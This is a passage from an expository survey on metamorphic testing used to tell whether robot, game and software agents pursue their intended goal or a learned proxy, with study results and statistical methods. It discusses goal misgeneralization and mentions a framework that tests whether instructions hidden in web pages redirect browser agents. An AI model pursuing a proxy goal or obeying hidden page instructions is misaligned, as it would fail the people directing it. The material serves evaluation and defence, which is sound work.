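The three consistency relations are goal-preserving, and the two variation relations are goal-moving. Valle and his co-authors tried all five relations on five models (OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1) that controlled two simulated robots. The first robot picked up objects and moved one object near another, and the second put objects on or in other objects. They chose 1,864 source cases in which the robot passed the success check and applied every relation to each, which gave 9,320 pairs of runs. They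 then counted violations at three thresholds and ran the success check on every follow-up case.

| Threshold | Violated the relation only | Failed the success check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m (strict) | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m (medium) | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m (lenient) | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

Under the strictest, middle and most lenient thresholds, 77%, 48% and 25% of the pairs violated their relation. These totals reflect the thresholds more than the robots, because the team had set the thresholds near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. About 80%, 50% and 20% of those distances therefore exceeded them.

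In total, 4,295 follow-up cases failed the success check. The relations also flagged 85% of these at the strict threshold but only 33% at the lenient one. Two experts examined a sample of 192 failures. Those found by the success check were mostly unfinished tasks, while those found by the relations were more often inefficient routes, unstable movements and collisions. Valle and colleagues recommend using both methods and consider the medium threshold the best compromise.

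Adding an object caused the most violations, with the highest rate in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task at the strict threshold and in 14 at the lenient one. Negation also caused relatively many violations and had the highest rate in four combinations at the lenient threshold. Synonyms and changes of brightness caused fewer violations at the medium threshold. However, the testers put the added object only 10 cm from the target. A robot might reasonably steer around something that close, so some of the violations from adding an object may be false alarms.

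### The right amount of movement to the wrong place

Both goal-moving relations check how much the trajectory changed, but not its outcome. A robot told not to pick the apple therefore satisfies the negation relation if it picks the apple by a sufficiently different route.

The relocation relation has a similar gap, because it limits how far the path moves but not in which direction. Suppose the gripper travels in a straight line from a fixed starting point to the apple, with α = 0.5 and β = 1.5. The Fréchet distance between two straight paths from the same start is the distance between their end points. If the tester moves the apple 20 cm to the right, the new end point must therefore lie between 10 and 30 cm from the old one. A robot that follows the apple passes, because its end point has moved 20 cm. A robot that ends up 20 cm to the left of the old position also passes, although it is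 now 40 cm from the apple. Setting α and β to 1 would not help, since every end point on a circle of radius 20 cm around the old one would still satisfy the relation.

The lower bound is still useful because a robot that always reaches for the apple's usual place fails it. Such a robot produces nearly the same trajectory twice, so d_F is close to 0. The relation therefore meets the separation condition for the proxy "go to the usual place", but it may not for a proxy such as "go to the red bowl" if the bowl stands within the permitted ring.

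A tester can close the gap by comparing directions as well as distances. Let g and g′ be the points where the gripper closes in the source and follow-up cases. The relation

‖(g′ − g) − Δp‖ ≤ ε

requires the grasp to move by the same amount and in the same direction as the apple, within a small margin ε. The robot that went left misses by 40 cm and fails. In a simulator, it is simpler still to record which object the gripper touches first.

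### Policies that do not need the instruction

Consider a policy that ignores its instruction completely. Its action depends only on what the camera sees, so for every observation o and every pair of instructions l and l′,

π(o, l) = π(o, l′).

In the same scene, any two instructions then produce the same trajectory, apart from chance variation. The Fréchet distance between them is 0, so the policy passes the synonym test and every other paraphrase test. It would fail a test of the negation relation, where a distance of 0 counts as a failure.

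A robot policy can look competent without receiving instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model trained on images alone that succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that received instructions.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, took instructions away from models that had been trained with them and tested the models on LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tabletop tasks. The average success rate of OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, and that of π0.5, a successor to π0, fell from 96.9% to 51.7%. In the part of LIBERO that varies the object to pick up, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without instructions (98.2%) as with them (98.4%). Both models fell to about 10% on LIBERO-Goal, the part where the scene stays the same and only the instruction distinguishes one task from another.

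In most of LIBERO, the scene alone identifies the task. The goals "do what the instruction says" and "do what is usually done in this scene" therefore require the same behaviour in training, as "go to the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), an extended version of the collection, begins with three observations of high-scoring models. When the testers replaced or removed the target object, the models still made the original grasping movement. When the testers replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens, the trajectories hardly changed. When they moved the target, the models still headed for its usual place in training.

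The paper cautions that these observations are qualitative and do not show that memorization caused the behavior. A robot that reaches for an empty spot may have misread the image. A meaningless instruction specifies no correct action, so a robot that carries out the most likely task for the scene has not clearly done anything wrong.

The same project then measured 17 policies on eight tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before a run and 20 made during it.

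| Condition | Success rates of the 17 policies | Drop for each policy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 63.8% to 98.5% | |
| Changes before the run | 33.9% to 71.2% | 25.1 to 41.8 |
| Changes during the run | 35.3% to 81.8% | 16.7 to 32.5 |

These changes all leave the robot's task the same. Rewording the instruction before the run was among the easiest changes for most policies to handle. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 94.6%, and π0.5 stayed at 93.3%. Both models also did very well in Fang's experiment with no instruction, so their results on reworded instructions are weak evidence that they use the words.

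The robots did much worse when the object was moved. Averaged over moves before and during the run, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 20.8% of attempts and π0.5 in 61.9%. But these rates do not distinguish a robot that went to the usual place from one that found the object and dropped it.

### Naming a different object in the same scene

The most direct way to change a robot's goal is to keep the scene the same and name a different object in the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way in simulation and two on real robots. Each of the ten simulated scenes held six objects. The newly named object was always visible and within reach, and in simulation it had also appeared in the training data. The researchers recorded which object the robot made a committed attempt to reach, and whether it completed the task with that object.

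| Setting | Model | Went for the named object | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

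The robots usually carried out the old task from start to finish, so clumsiness cannot explain these results. FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict future camera images, but this did not make them follow the new instruction.

The instructions still affected the models' behavior. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success on the original simulated tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. Jiang and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes identified the newly named object with high accuracy, so the network had encoded which object was named, although it rarely used this information to choose a target.

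If a test only measures whether the trajectory changed, a new instruction may disturb the robot's movement enough to satisfy the negation relation even though the robot still goes for the same object. The output relation therefore has to specify the object.

Fang and colleagues obtained similar results on LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 alternative tasks they wrote for LIBERO's scenes. With π0.5, the gripper touched the object named in the instruction 30.8% of the time and the object from the scene's original training task 65.6% of the time. With OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 4.7% and 83.6%.

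They also found a way to strengthen the influence of the words without retraining the model. At each step they compute the action a₁ that the model chooses with the instruction and the action a₀ that it chooses without one. The robot then carries out

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀).

The difference a₁ − a₀ is the effect of the instruction, and a value of ω above 1 amplifies it. With this method, π0.5 touched the named object in 40.5% of runs instead of 30.8%. Taking a₀ from a separate model trained only on images raised the rate to 46.3%. The improvement fits the evidence from the probes that the instruction has some effect, but usually too little to determine the target.

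π0.5 does not show this failure in every test. *InstructMove* (2026) uses scenes in which a robot needs the text to know which object to pick up. When testers changed the instruction in 100 of these scenes to name another visible object, π0.5 lifted that object 53% of the time. With the original instruction, it had lifted the original target 48% of the time. This differs from the LIBERO result, possibly because LIBERO's training data mostly pairs each scene with a single task.

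### Adding a tempting object

A tester can also keep the instruction the same and add or remove something that the robot may have learned to pursue. In one group of their alternative tasks, Fang and his co-authors removed the object that the robot had handled in the original training task, which the instructions did not mention. Averaged over three models, the success rate doubled from 20% to 40%, and the share of runs in which the gripper touched the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%.

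Clutter may cause some of this difference, since an extra object can block the gripper or hide the target. A tester could check by running each scene a third time with an object of similar size and position that was never a target in training. If the old training object reduces success much more than this neutral one, clutter is not the main cause.

Valle and colleagues' relation for adding an object has the right form for this test. They added objects irrelevant to the task, which suits a search for unstable movement. If the tester instead adds the object that training paired with the scene, the relation still preserves the instructed goal, and the test can distinguish an agent pursuing that goal from one pursuing its habitual goal.

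### Relations for a capability

These tests assume that the robot can find the object it was told to fetch. A robot that confuses left and right may take the wrong cup when asked for "the cup to the left of the plate", even if its goal is correct. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents metamorphic relations that test this kind of spatial skill.

One program asks a model about images from recorded runs of household robots, robot arms and drones, and checks whether the answers agree with one another. Three of its six relations concern logic. For example, if the model places A east of B, it must place B west of A. The other three concern geometry. The distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, and an object twice as far away should look half as tall.

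The researchers tested six models that handle both images and text, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 30,300 cases each. A model's score is the share of cases that end without a violation, averaged over eight spatial skills. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.52, while five people who answered a tenth of the cases scored 0.96. The models did worst on directions, scoring below 0.38, while most of their scores for distance, depth and size were above 0.5. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the scores may not describe current ones.

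None of the relations depends on what the agent is trying to do, so an agent could satisfy them all and still fetch the wrong object. Passing also does not guarantee that the agent has the skill being tested, because an agent that always swaps left and right gives consistent answers. Xu and colleagues measured this weakness by running their method and several other benchmarks on the same recorded runs. Human reviewers judged 1,080 of the detected errors to be relevant to the agents' tasks. The metamorphic relations had found 988 of these (91.5%), and the rest were consistent but wrong answers.

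Such relations are a useful second step after a tester sees a robot fetch the wrong object. If the robot's answers about the scene contradict one another, a lack of spatial skill becomes a more likely explanation.

### Software agents and the state they leave behind

Language models also control agents that use software, for example to search for flights or update customer records. *ReliabilityBench* evaluates such agents by the final state of the system, not by the text they produce.

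It describes a task by its wording d, the initial state S₀, the available tools, and a checker v that returns 1 if the final state meets the goal. A transformation rewords d, and the agent runs once with each wording, leaving the system in states S and S′. The usual relation is

v(S, S₀) = v(S′, S₀),

so both runs must succeed or both must fail. In the travel tasks, for instance, the checker looks up whether the chosen flight has a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name.

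Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% at the harder of two levels of rewording. The harder level also added irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of the task, so paraphrasing alone may not account for the whole drop. There were only 20 tasks, and each percentage covers 160 runs, so the drop amounts to 14 runs. GPT-4o did about as well at the harder level, with 88.8%, but both models are now old.

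The relation also needs the checker, so it does not remove the need for an oracle. The checker can judge each run separately, so comparing runs mainly shows which changes in wording cause failures. A tester without a checker could compare the relevant parts of S and S′ directly, such as the flight and the passenger's name, and ignore details like the booking number. That comparison could also reveal side effects, such as one run cancelling another booking.

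Like the paraphrase tests for robots, these rewordings cannot separate a goal from a proxy that coincides with it. Suppose an agent's task is to book the cheapest flight, and the cheapest flight always appears first in the search results. An agent that books the first result would succeed with every wording. A tester could separate the two goals in three ways:

- Change the prices so that the third flight is the cheapest, and keep the order. The booking should move to the third flight.
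- Put a more expensive flight at the top of the list. The booking should stay with the cheapest flight.
- Ask for the fastest flight, and make sure that it is neither the cheapest nor the first. The booking should move to the fastest flight.

The first and third tests move the goal, while the second moves only the proxy. In all three, the final state shows which flight the agent booked.

The agent tests that Zheng and colleagues review are mostly about reliability, efficiency and security. One of them, a framework called ASSURE for testing browser extensions that use AI, comes close to adding a tempting proxy. Some of its relations manipulate hidden text on web pages but keep the user's request the same, so an instruction concealed in a page should not redirect the agent.

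### Comparing actions by what they mean

In the flight example, an agent with the intended goal chooses "result 1" before the prices change and "result 3" afterwards. The literal actions differ, but both book the cheapest flight. To check an agent's choices across situations, a tester needs to describe actions in terms that keep their meaning when the situation changes.

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) developed such descriptions for the related problem of predicting what an agent would have done in a different situation, given what it did in one. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the alternative situation, a lion approaches in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the lion. Earlier methods work on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces.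 Because the agent chose "2" with the bear, these methods would raise the probability of "2" with the lion, and so would predict that a cautious agent becomes brave.

Pona and his co-authors add a variable Y for the meaning of an action A in a state S. Here Y is either "cautious" or "brave". The prediction then takes three steps:

1. Observe the meaning y of the agent's action in the original state, and work out which values of the hidden random factors behind Y could have produced it.
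2. Use those values to calculate the probability of each meaning y′ in the new state s′.
3. Convert the meanings back into actions, using

P(a′ | y′, s′) = P(y′ | a′, s′) P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′).

As a made-up example, suppose the agent would normally choose the three jungle options with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Options 1 and 3 are cautious, so the total probability of caution is 0.6. Suppose the first two steps raise this total to 0.9 because the agent hid from the bear. The third step divides the 0.9 between options 1 and 3 in their original proportions, giving each 0.45 and leaving 0.1 for facing the lion.

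Researchers altered the language model GPT-2-XL so that it wrote about women instead of men, then predicted how 250 of its short biographies would have turned out. The person's profession should have stayed the same, but it changed in 40% of cases with the token-based method and in 4% with the researchers' own method. Their method uses the original profession to make its prediction, so some of this consistency is built in.

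A metamorphic tester can usually run the agent in the second situation, so the tester doesn't need to predict its choice. The tester can borrow the variable Y by requiring the actions in both runs to have the same meaning. In the flight example, Y could be the price rank of the booked flight or its position in the list. After the prices change, an agent that looks for the cheapest flight books one with the same price rank but a different position, while an agent that books the first result books one with the same position but a different price rank. The tester can record both to see which feature the agent's choices follow.

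Pona and colleagues warn that too few categories can hide important differences and too many can make the results hard to interpret. If the tester records only that the agent booked a flight, both agents pass. If the tester requires the same flight number in both runs, the agent that correctly switches to the cheaper flight fails.

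## How to choose relations and decide that one has been violated

A tester can change thousands of things in a robot's kitchen, but most of them are irrelevant to the robot's goal. The tester can derive a false relation even from a well-chosen change, and an agent that acts partly at random will sometimes violate a true relation by chance.

### Where relations come from

Some relations follow from the structure of the task, such as the mirror symmetry of the corridor.

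Other relations come from the rules of a domain. Zheng and colleagues describe one system that extracts relations for self-driving cars from traffic laws, and another that derives them from tax law and checks how fast the tax rises across taxpayers with different incomes. Relations can also come from physical laws. Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, tested a simulated oil cooler for a ship's engine. If the engine load rises while the temperature and flow of the incoming cooling water stay the same, the oil and the outgoing water should eventually get warmer.

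Listing the features that training held fixed alongside the goal is more useful for testing goals than applying general patterns, because the agent could have learned to pursue any of those features instead. General patterns are quicker to apply. A tester can swap two inputs, add something irrelevant, or change the meaning of a request and expect a different answer. But these patterns don't reflect how the agent was trained, and proxy goals come from training.

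Suppose a household robot has the task "put the mug in the sink", and its developers find four things that were the same in every training scene.

| Same in every scene | Possible proxy | Change | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug was beside the kettle | Take whatever is beside the kettle | Move the mug to the table and put a white bowl beside the kettle | The mug is in the sink |
| The sink was at the left end of the worktop | Carry things to the left end | Move the sink to the right end and put a tray at the left end | The mug is in the sink |
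| The instruction named the mug | Do the usual job | Ask for the plate, and leave the mug in place | The plate is in the sink and the mug is not |
| The mug was red | Take the red object | Use a blue mug and put a red bowl on the table | The mug is in the sink |

The relations about the kettle, the sink and the instruction are goal-moving, while the colour relation moves only the proxy.

The bowls and the tray are decoys. If the tester moved the mug and left the space beside the kettle empty, a robot with the kettle proxy would close its gripper on nothing, which would look like a lack of skill. With a bowl there, the robot can pursue its proxy successfully, and the tester can see which goal it was pursuing.

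Changing one feature at a time helps to identify the proxy, but it can miss a robot that relies on several features together. Suppose the robot takes whichever object has the greatest number of familiar features. It would choose a red mug on the table over a white bowl beside the kettle, and a blue mug beside the kettle over a red bowl on the table. It wrongly takes the bowl only when the tester changes both color and location, putting a blue mug on the table and a red bowl beside the kettle.

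The list can also raise questions that the designers have not settled, like the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. If every mug in training was dirty, for instance, they have to decide whether the robot should put a clean one in the sink.

Such a list is fairly easy to write for a game whose code generates every level. For a robot trained on recorded demonstrations, the developers would have to search the recordings for features that never varied, and could easily overlook some.

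### Which relations find the most faults

The best evidence on how many relations a tester needs comes from ordinary software. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) trained computing students for three hours, then gave them ninety minutes per program to write relations for one or two of five Java programs. The students produced 99 different valid relations and 11 invalid ones. A trainer who knew the program could usually spot an invalid relation in less than a minute.

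The researchers tried the valid relations on 4,733 mutants, each with one small fault. For comparison, they also ran the mutants on 1,000 random inputs, once with no oracle, so that only crashes revealed faults, and once with the correct program as an oracle. They then measured how much of the gap between these two results the relations closed:

M = (n_relations − n_crashes) / (n_oracle − n_crashes)

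Each n is the number of mutants that a method detected. M is 0 if the relations do no better than waiting for crashes, and 1 if they do as well as the oracle.

Using all the relations for a program gave values of M between 0.96 and 1.18. M could exceed 1 because the follow-up cases included inputs that the oracle had not been given. On average, three to six randomly chosen relations were enough to reach 0.9, depending on the program. Nineteen of the 99 relations reached 0.9 alone, while 14 did not reach 0.1.

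Diversity partly explained why some sets of relations found more faults than others. Four experienced testers sorted the relations into groups of similar ones, and the researchers compared sets drawn from different groups with random sets of the same size. The diverse sets generally found more faults, and their results varied less. Both improvements were statistically significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of tester and program.

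Liu and colleagues assume that a faulty program is usually similar to the correct one, and they use this to explain why so few relations can be enough. For example, if a program should compute a polynomial of degree 3, a faulty version probably computes a different polynomial of about the same degree. Two different polynomials of degree 3 or less have the same value for at most three inputs, so almost any input reveals the fault.

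This reasoning does not apply to proxy goals, because a proxy can agree with the intended goal on every training level. The number of relations needed depends on how many plausible proxies there are. Terragni advises software teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their system. That seems a reasonable starting number here too, if each relation targets a different proxy.

Later research is mostly about which relations to run first. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) ranks them by the faults they found, or the code they executed, in earlier versions of a program. Code coverage is a poor guide for machine learning, because one input can execute all the code. *Data Diversity based Metamorphic Relation Prioritization* (2022) therefore ranks relations by how diverse their source and follow-up data are, which improved fault detection by up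 to 40% over ranking by coverage. *Optimizing Metamorphic Testing* (2024) compares how the program executes on the source and follow-up data, and improved on ranking by coverage by up to 31%.

For an agent, the closest equivalent is to prefer changes that require a good policy to behave very differently. This rule of thumb is useful, but it does not replace the separation condition. For example, mirroring the corridor reverses every step of a good policy but does not expose the "farther end" proxy.

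Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, searched for the best relations for testing two large language models. They found a few "silver bullet" relations that were especially good at confusing the models across text tasks. These relations would be useful for measuring robustness but may be a poor test of goals, because a failure reveals little about an agent's goal if the change would confuse the agent whatever it was pursuing.

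### Generating relations automatically

Writing relations by hand takes time and domain knowledge. In *GENMORPH*, Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues (2023) automated the work for Java methods with a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. GenMorph first picks a change to the input from a set of templates, such as swapping two arguments, adding a constant or reversing a list. It then searches for an output relation to go with that change.

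GenMorph scores a candidate relation on recorded runs of the original method and its mutants. The candidate raises a false alarm if the original violates it, and misses a fault if a mutant gives a wrong output but still satisfies it. GenMorph evolves two populations of candidates in parallel, one selected for few false alarms and the other for few missed faults, and regularly exchanges their best members.

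For a method that computes powers, kᵉ, GenMorph's search found that lowering the exponent by one should divide the result by k. One mutant violated this relation by returning −128 for both (−128)² and (−128)¹. From those runs alone, the search could also have produced the relation "lowering the exponent changes the result", which is false when k is 0 or 1. GenMorph therefore tests its relations on new inputs and discards any that raise a false alarm.

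The relations detected on average more than 20% of the mutants for 18 of the 23 methods tested, and more than 50% for ten. The share of generated relations that raised no false alarms ranged from 3% to 90%, depending on the method.

GenMorph treats the original program's behaviour as correct, and Ayerdi and colleagues warn that a person may need to check that the relations express what the program was meant to do. This check matters even more for goals, because a similar search given runs of the CoinRun agent could learn that a correct run ends at the right-hand wall. MDPMORPH's learned thresholds similarly accept whatever the original agent does. To avoid this, the search would need correct runs from an agent whose goal is known and incorrect runs from agents that pursue proxies.

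Language models can propose relations from a description of the system. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of relations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and also studied using GPT models to evaluate relations. A language model may overlook mistakes in relations written by a similar model, so a positive evaluation is not enough to show that the relations are valid.

Zheng and colleagues describe an early study in which ChatGPT proposed relations for nine systems, many of them vague, unjustifiable or incorrect. They also describe a larger study of 37 systems, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed correct relations that human testers had overlooked, along with plausible ones that were wrong. Current models are much stronger and probably make fewer mistakes.

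A more structured process can also help. For a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, one method had the model check its own proposals and revise them after feedback from experts. It found all 44 relations that the experts had identified and 24 more. Kulshreshtha and colleagues use one language-model agent to propose relations and another to check them for factual correctness, causal validity and testability. The checking agent can also make mistakes, so a person should still review the relations.

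For goals, the model also needs information about the agent's training. It might infer from the instruction "put the mug in the sink" that position and colour matter, but it could not infer that every mug in training had been red. The tester should give it a list of the features that were fixed in training, or the training data from which to make one.

### Checking a relation before using it

To check whether a relation is true of every correct policy, a tester can try to think of a correct policy that would violate it. For example, a language model might propose that if the tester adds a second mug to the kitchen, the robot should still put the first one in the sink. The instruction does not say which mug to take, so a correct policy could take the second one and violate the relation. The tester can fix this by requiring only that a mug ends up in the sink.

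Some relations hold in most situations but not all. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) points out that a violation may then mean that the relation does not apply to that kind of input, rather than that the system has a fault. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) proposes using methods such as fuzz testing (running many generated inputs) and rule mining to find out why violations occur. For example, if a robot violates a relation only when the mug is more than 80 cm away, the tester should check how far its arm can reach.

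The changed situation must also be solvable. A shortest-path calculation can show whether a maze is. For a robot arm, a person could try the task in the changed scene by remote control. The tester should also inspect the changes themselves. Zheng and colleagues cite a study which found that many publicly shared program transformations meant to preserve a program's meaning actually changed it.

Finally, a known good agent should pass. In a simulator, this could be a hand-written controller that reads the positions of the mug and sink directly and is programmed to bring them together. The agent under test cannot be used for this check, because the tester doesn't yet know its goal. If the controller fails in 5% of the changed scenes but in none of the originals, the changed scenes may be harder, and the tester should allow for that when judging the trained agent.

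A relation can be invalid even if one good agent satisfies it, just as GenMorph's false relation about exponents held for the runs GenMorph used. It helps to test the relation on several good agents that work in different ways, such as one that always takes the shortest route and another that keeps well away from obstacles.

### Mutants that pursue a proxy

A relation that good agents satisfy may still fail to detect a wrong goal. Software testers measure a relation's sensitivity by counting how many mutants (deliberately faulty versions of a program) it detects, but neither GenMorph's edited code nor MDPMORPH's damaged networks resemble an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

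Mutants used to measure sensitivity to goals should be competent agents trained on proxy goals. For CoinRun, a researcher could reward an agent for reaching the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin. The coin must be elsewhere in many of the training levels, because if it were always at that end, the mutant might learn to go for the coin. The researcher would then keep only mutants that finish ordinary levels about as often as the original agent. For each relation and each proxy, the researcher should report the share of mutants that the relation detects and the share of good agents that it wrongly flags.

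The main objection is the amount of training required. Damaging a network takes no training, whereas the CoinRun agent trained for 200 million steps. Training five agents for each of six proxies would take 30 runs, or 6 billion steps. Testing each agent on ten relations, with 100 pairs of runs per relation, would take 60,000 runs in total, which adds only 60 million steps at most if each run lasts up to 1,000 steps.

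Some substitutes require less training. In a simple game, a researcher can write the proxy policies by hand. Otherwise, the researcher can copy the trained agent and briefly continue training the copy with a reward for the proxy, which should preserve most of the agent's skills. This may be the only practical option for a large robot model.

These mutants may be easier to catch than agents that learned a proxy by accident. Seeing the coin still had some influence on the original CoinRun agent. A mutant trained to ignore the coin would probably miss it more often, so the detection rate for mutants could overstate how often the test would catch accidental proxies. The rate also covers only the proxies that somebody thought of.

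### Verdicts for agents that act partly at random

A test of an agent built on a language model can pass in one run and fail in the next, even if the agent hasn't changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to "flaky" tests in conventional software and finds that there is no comprehensive framework yet for managing it. Robots and game-playing agents can have the same problem if their policies or surroundings involve chance.

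A single violation is weak evidence that the change affects the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 96% of runs in both the source case and the follow-up case, so the change makes no difference to it. It will still succeed in the source run and fail in the follow-up run in about 4% of pairs (0.96 × 0.04). The chance of at least one such apparent violation among 100 pairs is 98%.

The relation should therefore compare probabilities. If p_S and p_F are the agent's true success rates in the source and follow-up cases, a tester can require

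p_F ≥ p_S − δ,

where δ is the tolerance, the largest drop that the tester is willing to accept. The true rates are unknown, so the tester has to decide from a limited number of runs.

A simple rule is to report a violation when the observed success rate drops by more than some cut-off. The table shows how often this rule would be wrong with 100 independent runs of each case. The good agent succeeds 96% of the time in both cases, while the faulty agent's success rate falls from 96% in one to 86% in the other.

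| Report a violation if the drop exceeds | Good agent flagged | Faulty agent missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 18% | 3% |
| 5 points | 2% | 13% |
| 10 points | 0.01% | about 55% |

A stricter cut-off misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms, and only more runs can reduce both errors together. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of relations. With a cut-off of 5 points and ten relations tested separately, the chance of at least one false alarm for the good agent is about 21%.

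An interval for the drop is more informative than a cut-off alone. Suppose an agent succeeds in 96 of 100 source runs and 81 of 100 follow-up runs. The observed drop is 0.15, and if all the runs are independent, its standard error is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 100 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 100) ≈ 0.044.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated drop of 15 percentage points, so it runs from about 6 to 24 points. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true drop.

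The verdict depends on the tolerance. If the tester accepts a drop of up to 5 points, the whole interval lies above the limit and the agent has violated the relation. If the tolerance is 10 points, the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable drops, so the tester cannot decide yet. Four times as many runs with the same success rates would narrow the interval to about 11 to 19 points, half its current width, and show a violation. The tester should fix the tolerance before seeing the results to avoid the temptation to pick one that gives the desired verdict.

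*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents built on language models, adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail for such cases. If a language model judges whether each run succeeded, its judgements may vary as well as the agent's behaviour, so the framework treats the agent and the judge as one random process. More runs will average out the judge's random errors, but not a consistent bias.

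Pairing the runs can reduce the data needed to decide whether the relation has been violated. The tester uses the same 100 levels for both cases, changing only what the relation requires, and gives both runs in a pair the same random seed where possible. A level that is hard for reasons unrelated to the change then tends to lower both success rates, so much of its effect cancels out.

Let b be the number of pairs in which only the source run succeeds, c the number in which only the follow-up run succeeds, and n the number of pairs. The observed drop is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

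√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the example, b − c must be 15. If b is 15 and c is 0, the 95% interval narrows slightly, to between 8 and 22 points. Pairing narrows the interval more when the levels vary more in difficulty. Suppose another agent succeeds in 70 source runs and 60 follow-up runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the interval is −3 to 23 points, so there may be no drop. If they are paired, with b equal to 12 and c equal to 2, the interval is 3 to 17 points.

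McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If the change had no effect on success, the success in each of these pairs would be equally likely to occur in the source case or the follow-up case. With b at 15 and c at 0, the chance that all 15 successes would occur in the source case is 1 in 2¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768.

Two runs that share a seed can still have different chance events, because the simulator may draw its random numbers in a different order once the agent acts differently. Zheng and colleagues point out that a language model's output can vary even when the model always picks the most probable next token, partly because of differences in hardware. The tester can still pair the runs by level or task, repeat each pair several times, and compare the average success rates within each pair.

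## When a violated relation shows a wrong goal

Statistics can establish that an agent really does worse after a change, but not why. Suppose a mouse almost always reaches the cheese in the top-right corner of a maze, and often misses it after the tester moves it. The mouse may be heading for the corner, but it may also have failed to see the cheese or to find a way there. A violation has at least five possible causes, and the tester can check for them in this order:

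| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The relation is false | Run agents known to pursue the intended goal on the same pairs | They violate it too |
| Chance | Repeat the pairs with new random seeds | The drop in success shrinks to within the tolerance |
| Misperception | Inspect the observations that the agent receives and what its network encodes | The goal is missing or in the wrong place |
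| Incompetence | Keep the new situation, but put the goal where the agent is known to reach it | The agent still fails |
| A wrong goal | Move the suspected proxy and leave the goal alone | The agent follows the proxy |

The order of the tests matters because each relies on the earlier ones. If good agents also violate the relation, for example, there is no point in asking what this agent could see. Several causes can operate at once, so finding one does not rule out the others.

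Whether an agent fails from incompetence or from a wrong goal affects what its developers should do next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of reward. Improving the model of the world would probably make the agent more competent in new situations. But if the model of reward is biased, the agent will also become better at pursuing the wrong goal.

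### Whether the agent perceived the goal

Misperception can look like a preference. In the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, so a square in the largest mazes becomes a patch two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time, and the gem about 20% of the time. An agent that can see the gem but not the line may go to the gem regardless of which it prefers.

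A tester can catch this problem by looking at the image at the agent's own resolution. But an agent may also receive an object's pixels and still misjudge where the object is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, as it moved through mazes drawn in text. They trained a probe on this activity to map what the model took each square to contain. The maps were about 70% accurate. They blurred the positions of the agent and the goal, but on average placed each within two steps of its true square.

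The researchers then checked the model's bad moves against these maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. Misperception could therefore explain many failures that might otherwise suggest a different goal. The true share may be lower, since an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look right by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real mazes better overall than they fitted the decoded maps, so the probe must have missed some of the maze information the model had encoded.

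The mouse probably runs to the corner even though its network detects the cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activity that corresponds to the layout of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, eleven of these channels tracked its position.

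### A control for capability

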